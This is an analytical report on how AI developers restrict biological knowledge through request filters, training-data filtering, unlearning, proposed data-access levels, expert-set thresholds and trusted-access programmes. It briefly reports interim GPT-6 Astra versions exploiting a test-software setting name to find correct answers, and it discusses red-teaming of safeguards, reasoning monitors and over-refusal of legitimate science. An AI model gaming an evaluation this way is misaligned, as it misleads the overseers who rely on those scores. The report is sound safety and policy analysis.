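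The published rules apply to farms mostly by implication. OpenAI's high-risk category isn't limited to agents that infect people, so it appears to include detailed help with growing a cattle virus for a vaccine. Anthropic's list names virology and toxicology without separating human from animal work, so it could cover a veterinary vaccine laboratory or a study of pesticide residues. When the company listed what it had opened in August, it mentioned healthcare professionals but not vets or agronomists. A vet interpreting a dog's blood test probably benefits from the change anyway, because the question closely resembles one about a human patient.

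Meanwhile, the US government has loosened one of its own controls on livestock research. A revision that took effect in early 2025 removed three species of *Brucella*, along with some other agents, from the select agent list. *Brucella abortus*, *B. melitensis* and *B. suis* mainly infect cattle, sheep and goats, and pigs, respectively. They also cause brucellosis in people, a long and debilitating illness that antibiotics can usually cure. The government judged that the three species no longer belonged on the list, which the law reserves for agents that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. Livestock researchers had long complained that the listing hindered vaccine work, because cattle vaccines have to be tested in cattle and few secure facilities can hold a herd.

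Delisting ended the registration and security checks, but laboratories that grow these bacteria still need BSL-3 containment. Under RefusalBench's rules, a *Brucella* protein would therefore move down only one tier, from dual-use to borderline. The July 2026 research policy doesn't depend on the list, so a *Brucella* experiment with a substantial risk of producing one of the seven dangerous results could still lose its federal funding.

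AI filters do not update automatically after such a revision. A classifier trained on decades of text describing *Brucella* as a potential weapon may still flag the name. Without published organism lists, a veterinary scientist can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic has accounted for the delisting.

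## Removing hazardous biology from training data

If a developer removed papers on *Brucella* from its model's training data while the bacteria were select agents, then even after they were delisted, the model would know little about the serious livestock disease they cause. Vets and vaccine developers would get the same poor answers as someone planning an attack. A developer that had used a request filter instead could retrain the filter.

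A request filter can use the question, the conversation and sometimes the user's account, whereas a training-data filter has only the document. The developer decides once whether to keep that document, for every later user and purpose. Some distinctions in the companies' published policies are hard to apply at this stage. For example, OpenAI gives the public general explanations but not working protocols, and a research paper often contains both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a filter working on whole documents must discard a lot of harmless text to catch short hazardous passages, and proposes removing only those passages.

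### Unlearning in 2024

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, a process called unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both an unlearning method and a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Experts removed sensitive questions from the test, so it measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly, through questions on closely related material.

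The method worked well on its own benchmark. It cut the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam with 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A larger model, Yi-34B, lost 3.9 points on MMLU.

The researchers also looked separately at the MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge they were removing. College biology scores held up, but virology scores dropped sharply, a loss those averages did not show.

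The choice of text to protect probably contributed. During unlearning, the method also trains the model to keep its normal behaviour on a set of harmless text. The researchers had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but Wikipedia articles worked better, because text too similar to the hazardous material taught the model what it was supposed to forget. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

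The hazard questions also cover some legitimate medicine. One group concerns viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, which *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges have significant benefits for gene therapy. Getting those questions wrong after unlearning counts as a success on the benchmark, even though the model has become less useful to gene therapists. Later studies of data filtering used the same questions.

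### How published filters choose documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a training-data filter for biology. The researchers, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text, and compared them.

Their filter begins with a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", which an AI model drew from the scientific papers behind the WMDP biology questions. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in. This step takes little compute and clears about 92% of documents. The strictest version drops the rest. The other versions pass the remaining documents to a classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, that scores each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous.

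The amount removed depends a lot on these choices. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised text, filtering by keywords alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier with a cautious cut-off of about 0.01 reduced this to 4.96%, and a cut-off of 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%. About three-fifths of the documents removed at the cautious cut-off therefore scored below 0.5, meaning that the classifier rated them more likely harmless than hazardous. Removing them creates a safety margin like the one around Fable 5's restricted category, but nobody will discover this one by submitting a request.

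O'Brien and colleagues say that they deliberately over-filtered. They used the WMDP questions as their target and chose not to define acceptable dual-use knowledge. The recommendation that accompanies BioTIER is to exclude only its narrowest set of topics from training. A developer who followed it would aim to remove much less.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The researchers scored every training document with a small classifier and removed those above an adjustable threshold. They also compared several classifiers on documents written by an AI model, and the best was a much larger model following written rules. But when they used it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better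 on questions about these weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones. Classifiers that screen user requests may have the same weakness if they learn from invented examples.

Developers have published little about how they filter training data for commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

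### What the tests could detect

Both studies found that filtering did little harm to general ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general tests and the filtered versions averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. However, O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology using only the high-school and college subjects from MMLU. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap so much with the WMDP questions.

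That choice is defensible if the aim is to measure unrelated damage, since the filter is meant to cause some loss in virology. But it means the harmless-biology test could not detect whether the model had become less useful to virologists or medical geneticists, who are among the people most likely to be affected. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

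Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. It found no significant drop in general chemistry and biology, the subjects where accuracy fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

We can learn very little about specialist fields from this result. Chen and colleagues also used the full MMLU exam, but virology is only one of its 57 subjects. If the subjects counted equally, a 20-point fall in virology would lower the overall score by about a third of a point. The unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above guessing on the hazardous questions, so it had little specialist knowledge to lose, whereas a stronger model could lose much more.

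Other experiments suggest that neighbouring fields are hard to separate. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained small models against it. The training also damaged the models' knowledge of biology. Limiting it to medical words reduced this damage but weakened the safeguard.

### Leaving out whole groups of viruses

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers can sort the data by organism, which is much easier than judging what a paper might enable someone to do.

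Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They were releasing the model for anyone to download and did not want it to help people design viruses that cause human disease. The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria.

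The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2's predictions did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, and when testers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. It performed well on human genes, including at classifying variants of a gene linked to breast cancer.

Excluding viruses by host has the same fault as other organism lists, because it also removes many harmless viruses. The rule that excludes smallpox also excludes adeno-associated virus, which many gene therapies depend on, and viruses that infect only tomatoes.

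Developers of other biological models have set different limits. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the open version of the protein model ESM3 excluded viral sequences and select agents from its training data, while the website for the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 filters requests and blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Protein Set Transformer is itself a model of viruses, and its developers decided that it posed little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect people.

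In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering barely changed performance on non-viral proteins but reduced it on viral ones, and the reduction was greater in larger models. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss, so filtering mostly weakened the models in a field of research that few people associate with biological weapons.

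Unlike the tests of filtered language models, these tests were designed to detect a loss in virology knowledge, and they did. The researchers count the loss as evidence that the filter works. Neither study tried to separate the knowledge an attacker would want from the knowledge a vaccine developer would want, and that may be impossible when whole groups of sequences are missing.

### Biosecurity data levels

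So far each developer has decided alone what to leave out. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose that governments grade biological data before AI developers get it. They define five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from the data. The name is modeled on biosafety levels (BSLs), but the scales are unrelated, so data from a BSL-3 laboratory need not be BDL-3.

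| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
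| BDL-4 | Changes that would make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing system, and only checked results could leave. The rules would cover privately funded laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body.

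Bloomfield and colleagues say the vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0, but they give no percentage. The introduction to a podcast interview with one of them, Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, gives an estimate of 1% for the restricted share. Even if that is right, the share could be far higher in virology, because BDL-1 may include ordinary genome sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants. Most new data in the field could then come with conditions, even if those conditions were light.

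The definitions of the numbered levels are also not fully settled. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague, but they define their own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated to enable" a model to learn. They want a new expert board to turn the levels into objective rules. They also acknowledge an untested assumption that a model needs data on how viruses behave to learn the most worrying abilities. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do, and if that approach works generally, the levels would need revision.

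Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The paper reports only that they endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who supports the controls, makes the most developed objection on behalf of open data. It examines how the levels would have applied in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells. Vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have been BDL-3 or BDL-4.

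The proposal includes an exception under which officials should lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion article in *Science*, suggests that expert panels could provide for this. But in January 2020 nobody knew how large the outbreak would become, and a panel might not yet have met. The objection is strong, though it concerns the speed of the exception more than the idea of grading data. An exception that took effect automatically would answer much of it.

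Delay is also a risk outside emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists find their decisions difficult or impossible to appeal. The guaranteed deadlines are meant to prevent similar delays, but they will only work if someone pays for enough reviewers.

### Differences from a request filter

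Mistakes are easier to reverse in a request filter than in a training-data filter. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's request filter about two months after launch without replacing the model. A developer that finds its training-data filter removed too much immunology may have to train a new model, which is the most expensive step. The developer may also never discover the mistake, because a model that never read the relevant papers gives worse answers that look like any other gap in its knowledge. With a request filter, a scientist whose question triggers it usually gets a notice and can complain. Further training can also restore some of what a developer removed, so excluding data is not a permanent safeguard.

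A government can release restricted data later, but as Axios notes, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. For this reason, the data-level proposal covers only newly created data. The inability to undo a release is also a reason for caution when a dataset's danger is unclear, except in an outbreak, when researchers can't recover the weeks they lose waiting for data either.

A company that filters requests can easily make exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic can give approved laboratories looser safeguards, as it does with Mythos 5.2, because the knowledge is already in the model. If the knowledge was excluded from training, loosening safeguards can't provide it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let its model use it only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines the knowledge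 to one part of a model, so that the developer can produce one version with it and one without. Both approaches would let the company give only some users access, but it would have to vet people again.

The data levels include vetting for who can train a model on the data, but not for who can ask that model a question. A virologist approved for BDL-4 data might still be unable to take the resulting model out of the secure system, which should block the export of models trained on the most hazardous material.

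The largest difference is probably the loss of defensive research. A virologist blocked by one company's filter can try another company, but when the developers of the main open models all leave out the same viruses, every laboratory that relies on those models has the same gap. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) describes excluding "large swaths" of data as the main option for limiting it, and notes that the most competitive AI systems use all the data available.

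Some virologists say this is already hurting their field. In *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) write that a "safety-driven blind spot" has left them without powerful models suited to viruses. They built their own, LucaVirus, to find unknown viruses, work out what viral proteins do, predict how viruses might evolve and identify promising antibodies. They also attribute the lack of suitable models to the scarcity of viruses in general training data and to viruses' unusual genetic rules. Still, their complaint about safety fits the measurements from Evo 2. The team built LucaVirus with help from Alibaba's cloud business, and few virology laboratories could do the same.

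Leaving out the viruses may benefit other biologists. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2 in full, including its code and training data, and the exclusion made that easier to justify. A plant geneticist can therefore use the model without an account, a filter or an approval process, but a plant virologist gets a model that was not trained on plant viruses.

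## How domain experts help set the boundary

To filter training data or users' questions, AI developers have to judge what a piece of biological information would help someone do, and they turn to biologists for that judgement. OpenAI's publications show how biologists influence its whole process, from imagining an attack to choosing which test scores should cause alarm.

### Experts in OpenAI's process

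OpenAI said in June 2025 that it had consulted outside experts at every stage. Academic researchers and specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism helped shape the threat model, the capability tests and the usage policies. When the company moved on to safeguards, people with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped create and check the evaluation data. Other experts then tried to break the safeguards.

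Experts probably had the most influence over which research the safeguards affect when they helped develop the threat model. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but the experts were also worried that a model could help people with existing expertise create, modify and use known threats. OpenAI added protection against this before launching ChatGPT agent. As with Anthropic's upper threshold, guarding against malicious experts makes it much harder to allow specialists' questions.

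Outside experts validated the sequence of steps that informed OpenAI's categories of biological content. OpenAI does not say whether the experts wrote any of the categories' wording.

Biologists affect the boundary most directly when they label examples. For ChatGPT agent, they labelled the hard cases that OpenAI used to test the reasoning monitor. The company describes the labels as "cross calibrated", which presumably means the experts compared their decisions and agreed on a common standard. Without one, the monitor's score would depend partly on which expert labelled which case.

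Calibration makes labels consistent, but experts can still agree on a wrong label, and the final labels don't show how often the experts first disagreed. OpenAI has not published the number of labellers or their rate of agreement, which makes the monitor's error rate harder to interpret. If a monitor made the same judgments as a competent virologist who agreed with the final labels on 80% of cases, the test would count it as wrong on the other 20%. Some of the monitor's apparent false positives may therefore be cases on which biologists disagree.

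OpenAI says that biology experts and its own employees "validated" the test examples for its 2026 models. It does not say who originally assigned the labels.

### Testers who reported over-refusal

The 16 specialists who tried to get dangerous content out of ChatGPT agent had all worked on earlier tests of this kind for OpenAI. They made 110 submissions they thought were unsafe and flagged 69 others they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 cases of over-refusal.

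These 25 cases are 14% of the 179 submissions, but that is not a refusal rate. The testers were trying to extract dangerous content, so the agent should have declined many of their requests, and OpenAI does not report how many harmless requests the agent answered. The testers also had little reason to report unhelpful answers about safe biology, so they may have seen more over-refusals than they flagged.

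OpenAI explains how it dealt with the 16 submissions that exceeded its risk thresholds, but not what it did about the 25 over-refusals.

For its most sophisticated tests, OpenAI pairs biologists with expert red teamers, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, because few people have both skills. It notes that most expert red teamers may not be able to tell whether a biological answer is harmful. Most biologists, meanwhile, have little experience exploiting models.

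Experts also help after launch, when OpenAI reviews accounts that may be trying to create a biological threat. To test this process, the company ran two days of the testers' traffic through it. Every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. The bans were correct because the testers were behaving like attackers, but this also meant the exercise didn't test whether reviewers can tell an attacker from a virologist who keeps rewording a blocked question. A 2025 Frontier Model Forum document, which drew on discussions with biosafety and biosecurity experts, lists the risk of flagging benign research behaviour as a limitation of this kind of monitoring.

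### When the experts disagree

OpenAI lists "Policy Gray Areas", where experts don't fully agree, among the risks that remain after its safeguards. It accepts that some high-risk content may get through as a result, but considers this risk small enough because its policy errs on the side of caution.

OpenAI doesn't explain what this means for scientists. If experts disagree about whether a kind of help is dangerous, a cautious policy will tend to restrict it. Scientists in a field with many unsettled questions about misuse will therefore get fewer answers than those in a field that experts agree is safe, even if the disputed work later turns out to be harmless.

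The published figures give some idea of how much experts differ. Testers thought 110 of the 179 submissions were unsafe, but only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds when the company scored them with an expert's guidance. At least 94 of those 110 therefore fell below the thresholds. The two judgements may not measure the same thing, since a tester could object to a single dangerous detail while the scoring rewarded a more complete answer.

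On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the most common expert answer was correct on 80% of the questions, but an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%. If every expert answered all 60 questions, about four in five of them must have departed from the most common answer on at least ten. They disagreed this often on questions with known right answers, and there is no such answer to how much detail to give a stranger about growing a virus.

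### Choosing the scores that cause alarm

Experts also provide the scores that companies compare their models with. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI uses the 80% score as its threshold, though it could have used the 63%. The choice determined the result in July 2025, when every model OpenAI tested beat the lower score and none beat the higher one.

Many of these comparison scores come from small groups. Nineteen scientists took OpenAI's test on published laboratory protocols, and 12 took the one on unpublished protocols. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on a few scores near the top. OpenAI also described the 54% threshold for the published protocols as the experts' consensus score in 2025, but as the 80th percentile in 2026.

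According to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists to set thresholds for the scores that would matter on two of its biological design tests. One test gives a model five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target, and the threshold is a 30% success rate. In the other, the model designs DNA sequences, and the threshold is beating a freely available design tool 90% of the time.

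OpenAI set the protein-binding threshold fairly high because errors compound in biological research. A project with three steps that each succeed 10% of the time will succeed once in 1,000 attempts, compared with 27 times if each step succeeds 30% of the time. For the DNA threshold, OpenAI thought that only a high win rate against the rival design tool was likely to mark a real change in ability, because that tool is fairly simple and widely available.

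Thresholds like these are based on what a model can do. A score above 30% on the protein test would be evidence that the model could help an expert develop a new threat, so OpenAI might class it as Critical and add safeguards. But OpenAI couldn't determine from the score which requests those safeguards should block. Drug developers routinely look for proteins that bind to a target, and their requests for help are the same whether the model succeeds 10% or 40% of the time. Someone would still have to decide whether to restrict protein design, for which targets and for which users.

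A developer can also change the restrictions without a change in test results. GPT-6 Astra scored below every Critical threshold, yet OpenAI trained it to be able to refuse more dual-use requests from high-risk users.

Two months after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the two tests that used these thresholds. Some interim versions of Astra had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many of the five proteins were correct. The DNA test scored designs against another AI model's predictions, not laboratory measurements. Agreement among the 20 experts on the right threshold could not have fixed either problem.

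OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts about three replacement tests.

| Test | Experts surveyed | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding (retired) | 20 | 30% | 0% |
| DNA design (retired) | 20 | 90% | 11.3% |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 14 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interactions between viruses and host cells | 14 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | 14 | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

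OpenAI writes that setting an indicative threshold for each of the new tests "is difficult", and it expects to revise its methods and thresholds. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, it also had difficulty determining what level of ability called for its next tier of safeguards, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

OpenAI has not published the spread of answers in either survey. Twenty experts who all suggested about 30% would produce the same average as ten who suggested 10% and ten who suggested 50%. A Delphi study can reveal such a split, because experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. OpenAI's descriptions of its two surveys mention no repeated rounds of questions for the experts, though they mention "rounds of internal discussion" for the newer tests.

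### Published expert work outside the companies

Other organisations have asked experts to rate AI tools, identify dangerous abilities or estimate risks. Their results can help set the boundary, but none of them sorts individual requests into hazardous and legitimate.

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, built a Global Risk Index for AI tools made for biology, such as models that design proteins. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues write that the index rates each tool on its maturity, its availability and the abilities that could help with misuse. They note that it doesn't name the final tools it assessed, so scientists can't check how it rated the ones they use. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a follow-on project.

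Such a rating covers everything a tool can do. Presenting the index in *Global Risk Index*, Zakaria (2026) points out that the same tools could speed up drug and vaccine discovery, and treats them as a different kind of threat from large language models. The index is therefore more useful for deciding who should have a tool than for deciding which questions a chatbot should answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes tools roughly by function, concentrating on those that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning and mostly leaving aside defensive and analytic ones.

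Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), use earlier studies of dual-use research to work out which abilities of biological AI models, rather than which particular tools, deserve concern. Their approach draws on decades of thought by scientists and officials, in the tradition of the Fink report. But they argue from past work and did not poll biologists, so the paper doesn't measure how many would agree with the result. The authors' fields include health security, health policy, law and chemical engineering.

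RAND also held a workshop with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organisation, alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions filled in questionnaires beforehand and then discussed risk thresholds, safeguards and research priorities. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* states that scientists and policymakers lack a comprehensive understanding of how capable the leading models are and how much biological harm they might enable. This gap makes it much harder to agree on a risk threshold.

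GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closest to putting numbers on expert opinion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated how many deaths a year to expect from epidemics started by lone attackers. Each gave low, middle and high figures, and GovAI reported the medians. A median of so few answers is a weak summary because it doesn't show how far apart the most and least worried people are. GovAI calls for better evidence and more expert discussion of the assumptions.

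Agreement among experts is also less informative when they all rely on the same weak evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the public studies of AI and biological risk and found them nascent, often speculative and limited in their methods. The evidence has since improved, for example with the large laboratory trial described earlier. But that trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, so experts still have to extrapolate when judging what a 2026 model could do for a skilled team.

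### What expert agreement can settle

A virologist can judge whether a protocol would work, whether an answer supplies the detail people usually get stuck on, and whether a competent student could find that detail in a textbook. These are questions of fact, so although experts may get them wrong, better evidence should reduce their disagreements.

How much research to give up for a small reduction in risk is a different kind of question. Suppose ten virologists agree on all the facts about one kind of troubleshooting help. Blocking it would take 1,000 working days a year from legitimate researchers, and would reduce by one in a million the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Each year, the block would save an average of one life and use up about four years of a scientist's work.

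The ten could still disagree about whether to block it. One might put more weight on preventing a catastrophe than the average does, because a society may not recover from a million deaths at once. Another might object to imposing a guaranteed loss on thousands of honest people to prevent something that will almost certainly never happen. Knowing about viruses gives neither of them special authority on this question. OpenAI made the same kind of judgement when it decided to err on the side of caution, and expert labelling could not have settled it.

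Some of the disagreement is factual, though. How much harm is done by losing four years of research depends on what the research would have produced. If it would have brought forward a vaccine that saves hundreds of lives, the block causes more deaths than it prevents. Vaccine developers, doctors and agricultural scientists know a good deal about what such research could produce, whereas bioterrorism specialists have no particular expertise in it.

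### Who is on the panels

The published descriptions of these panels emphasise security and virology.

| Panel | Size | Backgrounds named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threat-model advisers (2025) | Not stated | Biosecurity, virology, computational biology |
| OpenAI's safeguard testers (2025) | 16 | PhDs relevant to biosafety |
| OpenAI's capability reviewers (2025) | 7 | Fields relevant to biosafety and biosecurity |
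| OpenAI's workshop (2026) | 25 | Virologists, synthetic biologists, AI-biology researchers, biosecurity leaders |
| RAND and NTI's workshop (2025) | About 25 | Government, industry, research institutions |
| GovAI's reviewers | 11 | Subject experts, superforecasters |

At its two-day workshop in 2026, OpenAI asked participants to help it prepare for models that might reach the Critical level. They helped define the obstacles that hold attackers back and choose tests for them, and they added to the list of safeguards OpenAI is considering. Their advice could affect what future models refuse.

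None of the descriptions in the table mentions practising clinicians, plant scientists or vets. Some may have taken part, since the descriptions are short and some biosecurity specialists trained as doctors. The selection also makes sense, because a company that wants to know how someone might misuse a virus should ask people who study viruses and weapons. A wheat geneticist would have little to add to that question.

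The same organisations also appear repeatedly. SecureBio reviewed OpenAI's threat model, wrote several of the tests that OpenAI uses and examined its models before release. It also built BioTIER and advised Anthropic on its 2025 threat model. The signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* include people from Anthropic, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which employs some of the researchers behind the list of worrying abilities. Others come from a DNA synthesis company and a coalition that funds vaccines, so the signatories are not all security specialists. Overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and these people know the subject well, but when several of these groups reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent confirmations would be.

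The evidence that the choice of experts shifts the boundary is indirect. Specialists helped write both of the outside benchmarks described earlier, yet the two treat almost the same request, for a protein that binds to a toxin, in opposite ways. The builders' priorities evidently affect the labels. It is less clear which way a particular profession would push the boundary. Virologists know best which techniques would help an attacker, but they also lose the most when a filter blocks those techniques.

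The task a company gives its experts may matter as much as which experts it chooses. OpenAI's 16 testers had the training to recognise needless caution, and they reported it 25 times even though their task was to find danger. Their reports might have been very different if OpenAI had asked them to spend the time on their ordinary laboratory work.

The missing professions probably matter most in agriculture, since OpenAI's high-risk category appears to include cattle viruses. A livestock virologist could explain how much vaccine work depends on growing such a virus, and how much an attacker would gain from help growing it. OpenAI's published accounts don't mention anyone from that field.

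## Access for verified researchers

A livestock virologist has no say in where OpenAI draws its boundary, but may be able to get a detailed answer about growing a cattle virus by joining a trusted access programme. In such a programme, the developer loosens its restrictions for users it has vetted.

OpenAI has several such programmes. Selected institutions that already have service agreements can ask their account representative about the Life Science Research Special Access Program. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. OpenAI also makes GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life scientists. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it launched in April for US enterprise customers and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September.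 A related scheme, Rosalind Biodefense, sponsors access for teams building defences against outbreaks and attacks.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is the product page for the model that approved biologists can use.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval adds | What stays off limits | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Weaponization and other acute risks | OpenAI watches closely for abuse |
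| OpenAI trusted access for biology | Organisations whose biology purpose fits their mission | General models for approved biology work | Anything outside the approved uses | The customer names a person to oversee access |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements, US university laboratories | Specialised models in two tiers | Use by outsiders or in products for customers | Stricter in the lower tier |
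| Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and company teams in any country | Sponsored GPT-Rosalind and launch support | Dangerous gain-of-function research | OpenAI can narrow or revoke access |
| Anthropic's verification programme | Life sciences researchers | Mythos 5.2 | Weapons development, under the usage policy | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |

### What the companies check

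OpenAI's form for its general models is the most specific about vetting. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. Their research purpose must match the organisation's mission. The organisation must attest that it has misconduct policies with a way to report violations, basic controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees the programme's use. It must also report any known or suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours.

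The insider controls address a weakness in vetting. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check of identity and employer.

The approved uses are broad, including developing vaccines and treatments, public health work, biosafety, supervised teaching and the research investors do before buying into a life-science company. A vaccine developer limited to general answers under OpenAI's standard policy could easily describe its work as one of these uses.

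For the older special access programme, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's product page describes the users of Mythos 5.2 only as vetted organisations and life scientists, without explaining how the company vets them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of GPT-Rosalind. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though the Research models are more capable. This would make sense if OpenAI vets Research applicants more closely before giving them access.

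Approval is narrow in scope. A laboratory with Discovery access needs a further review to move up to Research, and approval to use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT does not extend to the API. An existing approval also does not cover a colleague's department just because the colleague has a university email address.

OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense in May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, among the first users. OpenAI is also giving access to GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied teams, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

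OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets one explicit limit on the biodefence work. A footnote states that approved uses exclude designing, planning or carrying out dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in the 2025 executive order "or any successor U.S. government framework". The company wrote this in June, so the exclusion presumably now follows the definition in the July policy. This is a rare case of an AI developer tying a restriction to a rule that scientists can read. However, the restriction may be as unclear as the U.S. government's definition, and users in other countries would have to follow that definition too.

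Neither company states on these pages how many organisations have applied, how many it has approved or how long applicants wait. The wording suggests that few organisations have the highest level of access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind Research to "a limited set" of organisations, and Anthropic described access to the previous Mythos model in similar terms.

### Why the same question can get two answers

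The argument for trusted access is that the risk of answering a question depends on who is asking. A filter that treats everyone alike has to be strict enough for the riskiest user, so it blocks vaccine laboratories too.

In an invented example, a developer blocks any request that has more than a 1% chance of helping someone who means harm. Ten thousand people want detailed help with a particular virus, and 200 of them (2%) are malicious, though the real share is surely far lower. The developer can't tell which people are malicious, so it blocks all 10,000.

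It then starts a vetting programme that approves 90% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones.

| | Apply | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,800 | 8,820 |
| Malicious | 200 | 20 |
| Malicious share | 2% | 0.23% |

Among approved users, the chance that a request comes from someone malicious is now well under 1%, so the developer can answer the question for them and keep blocking it for everyone else. The developer's view of the virus and of how much risk is acceptable has not changed.

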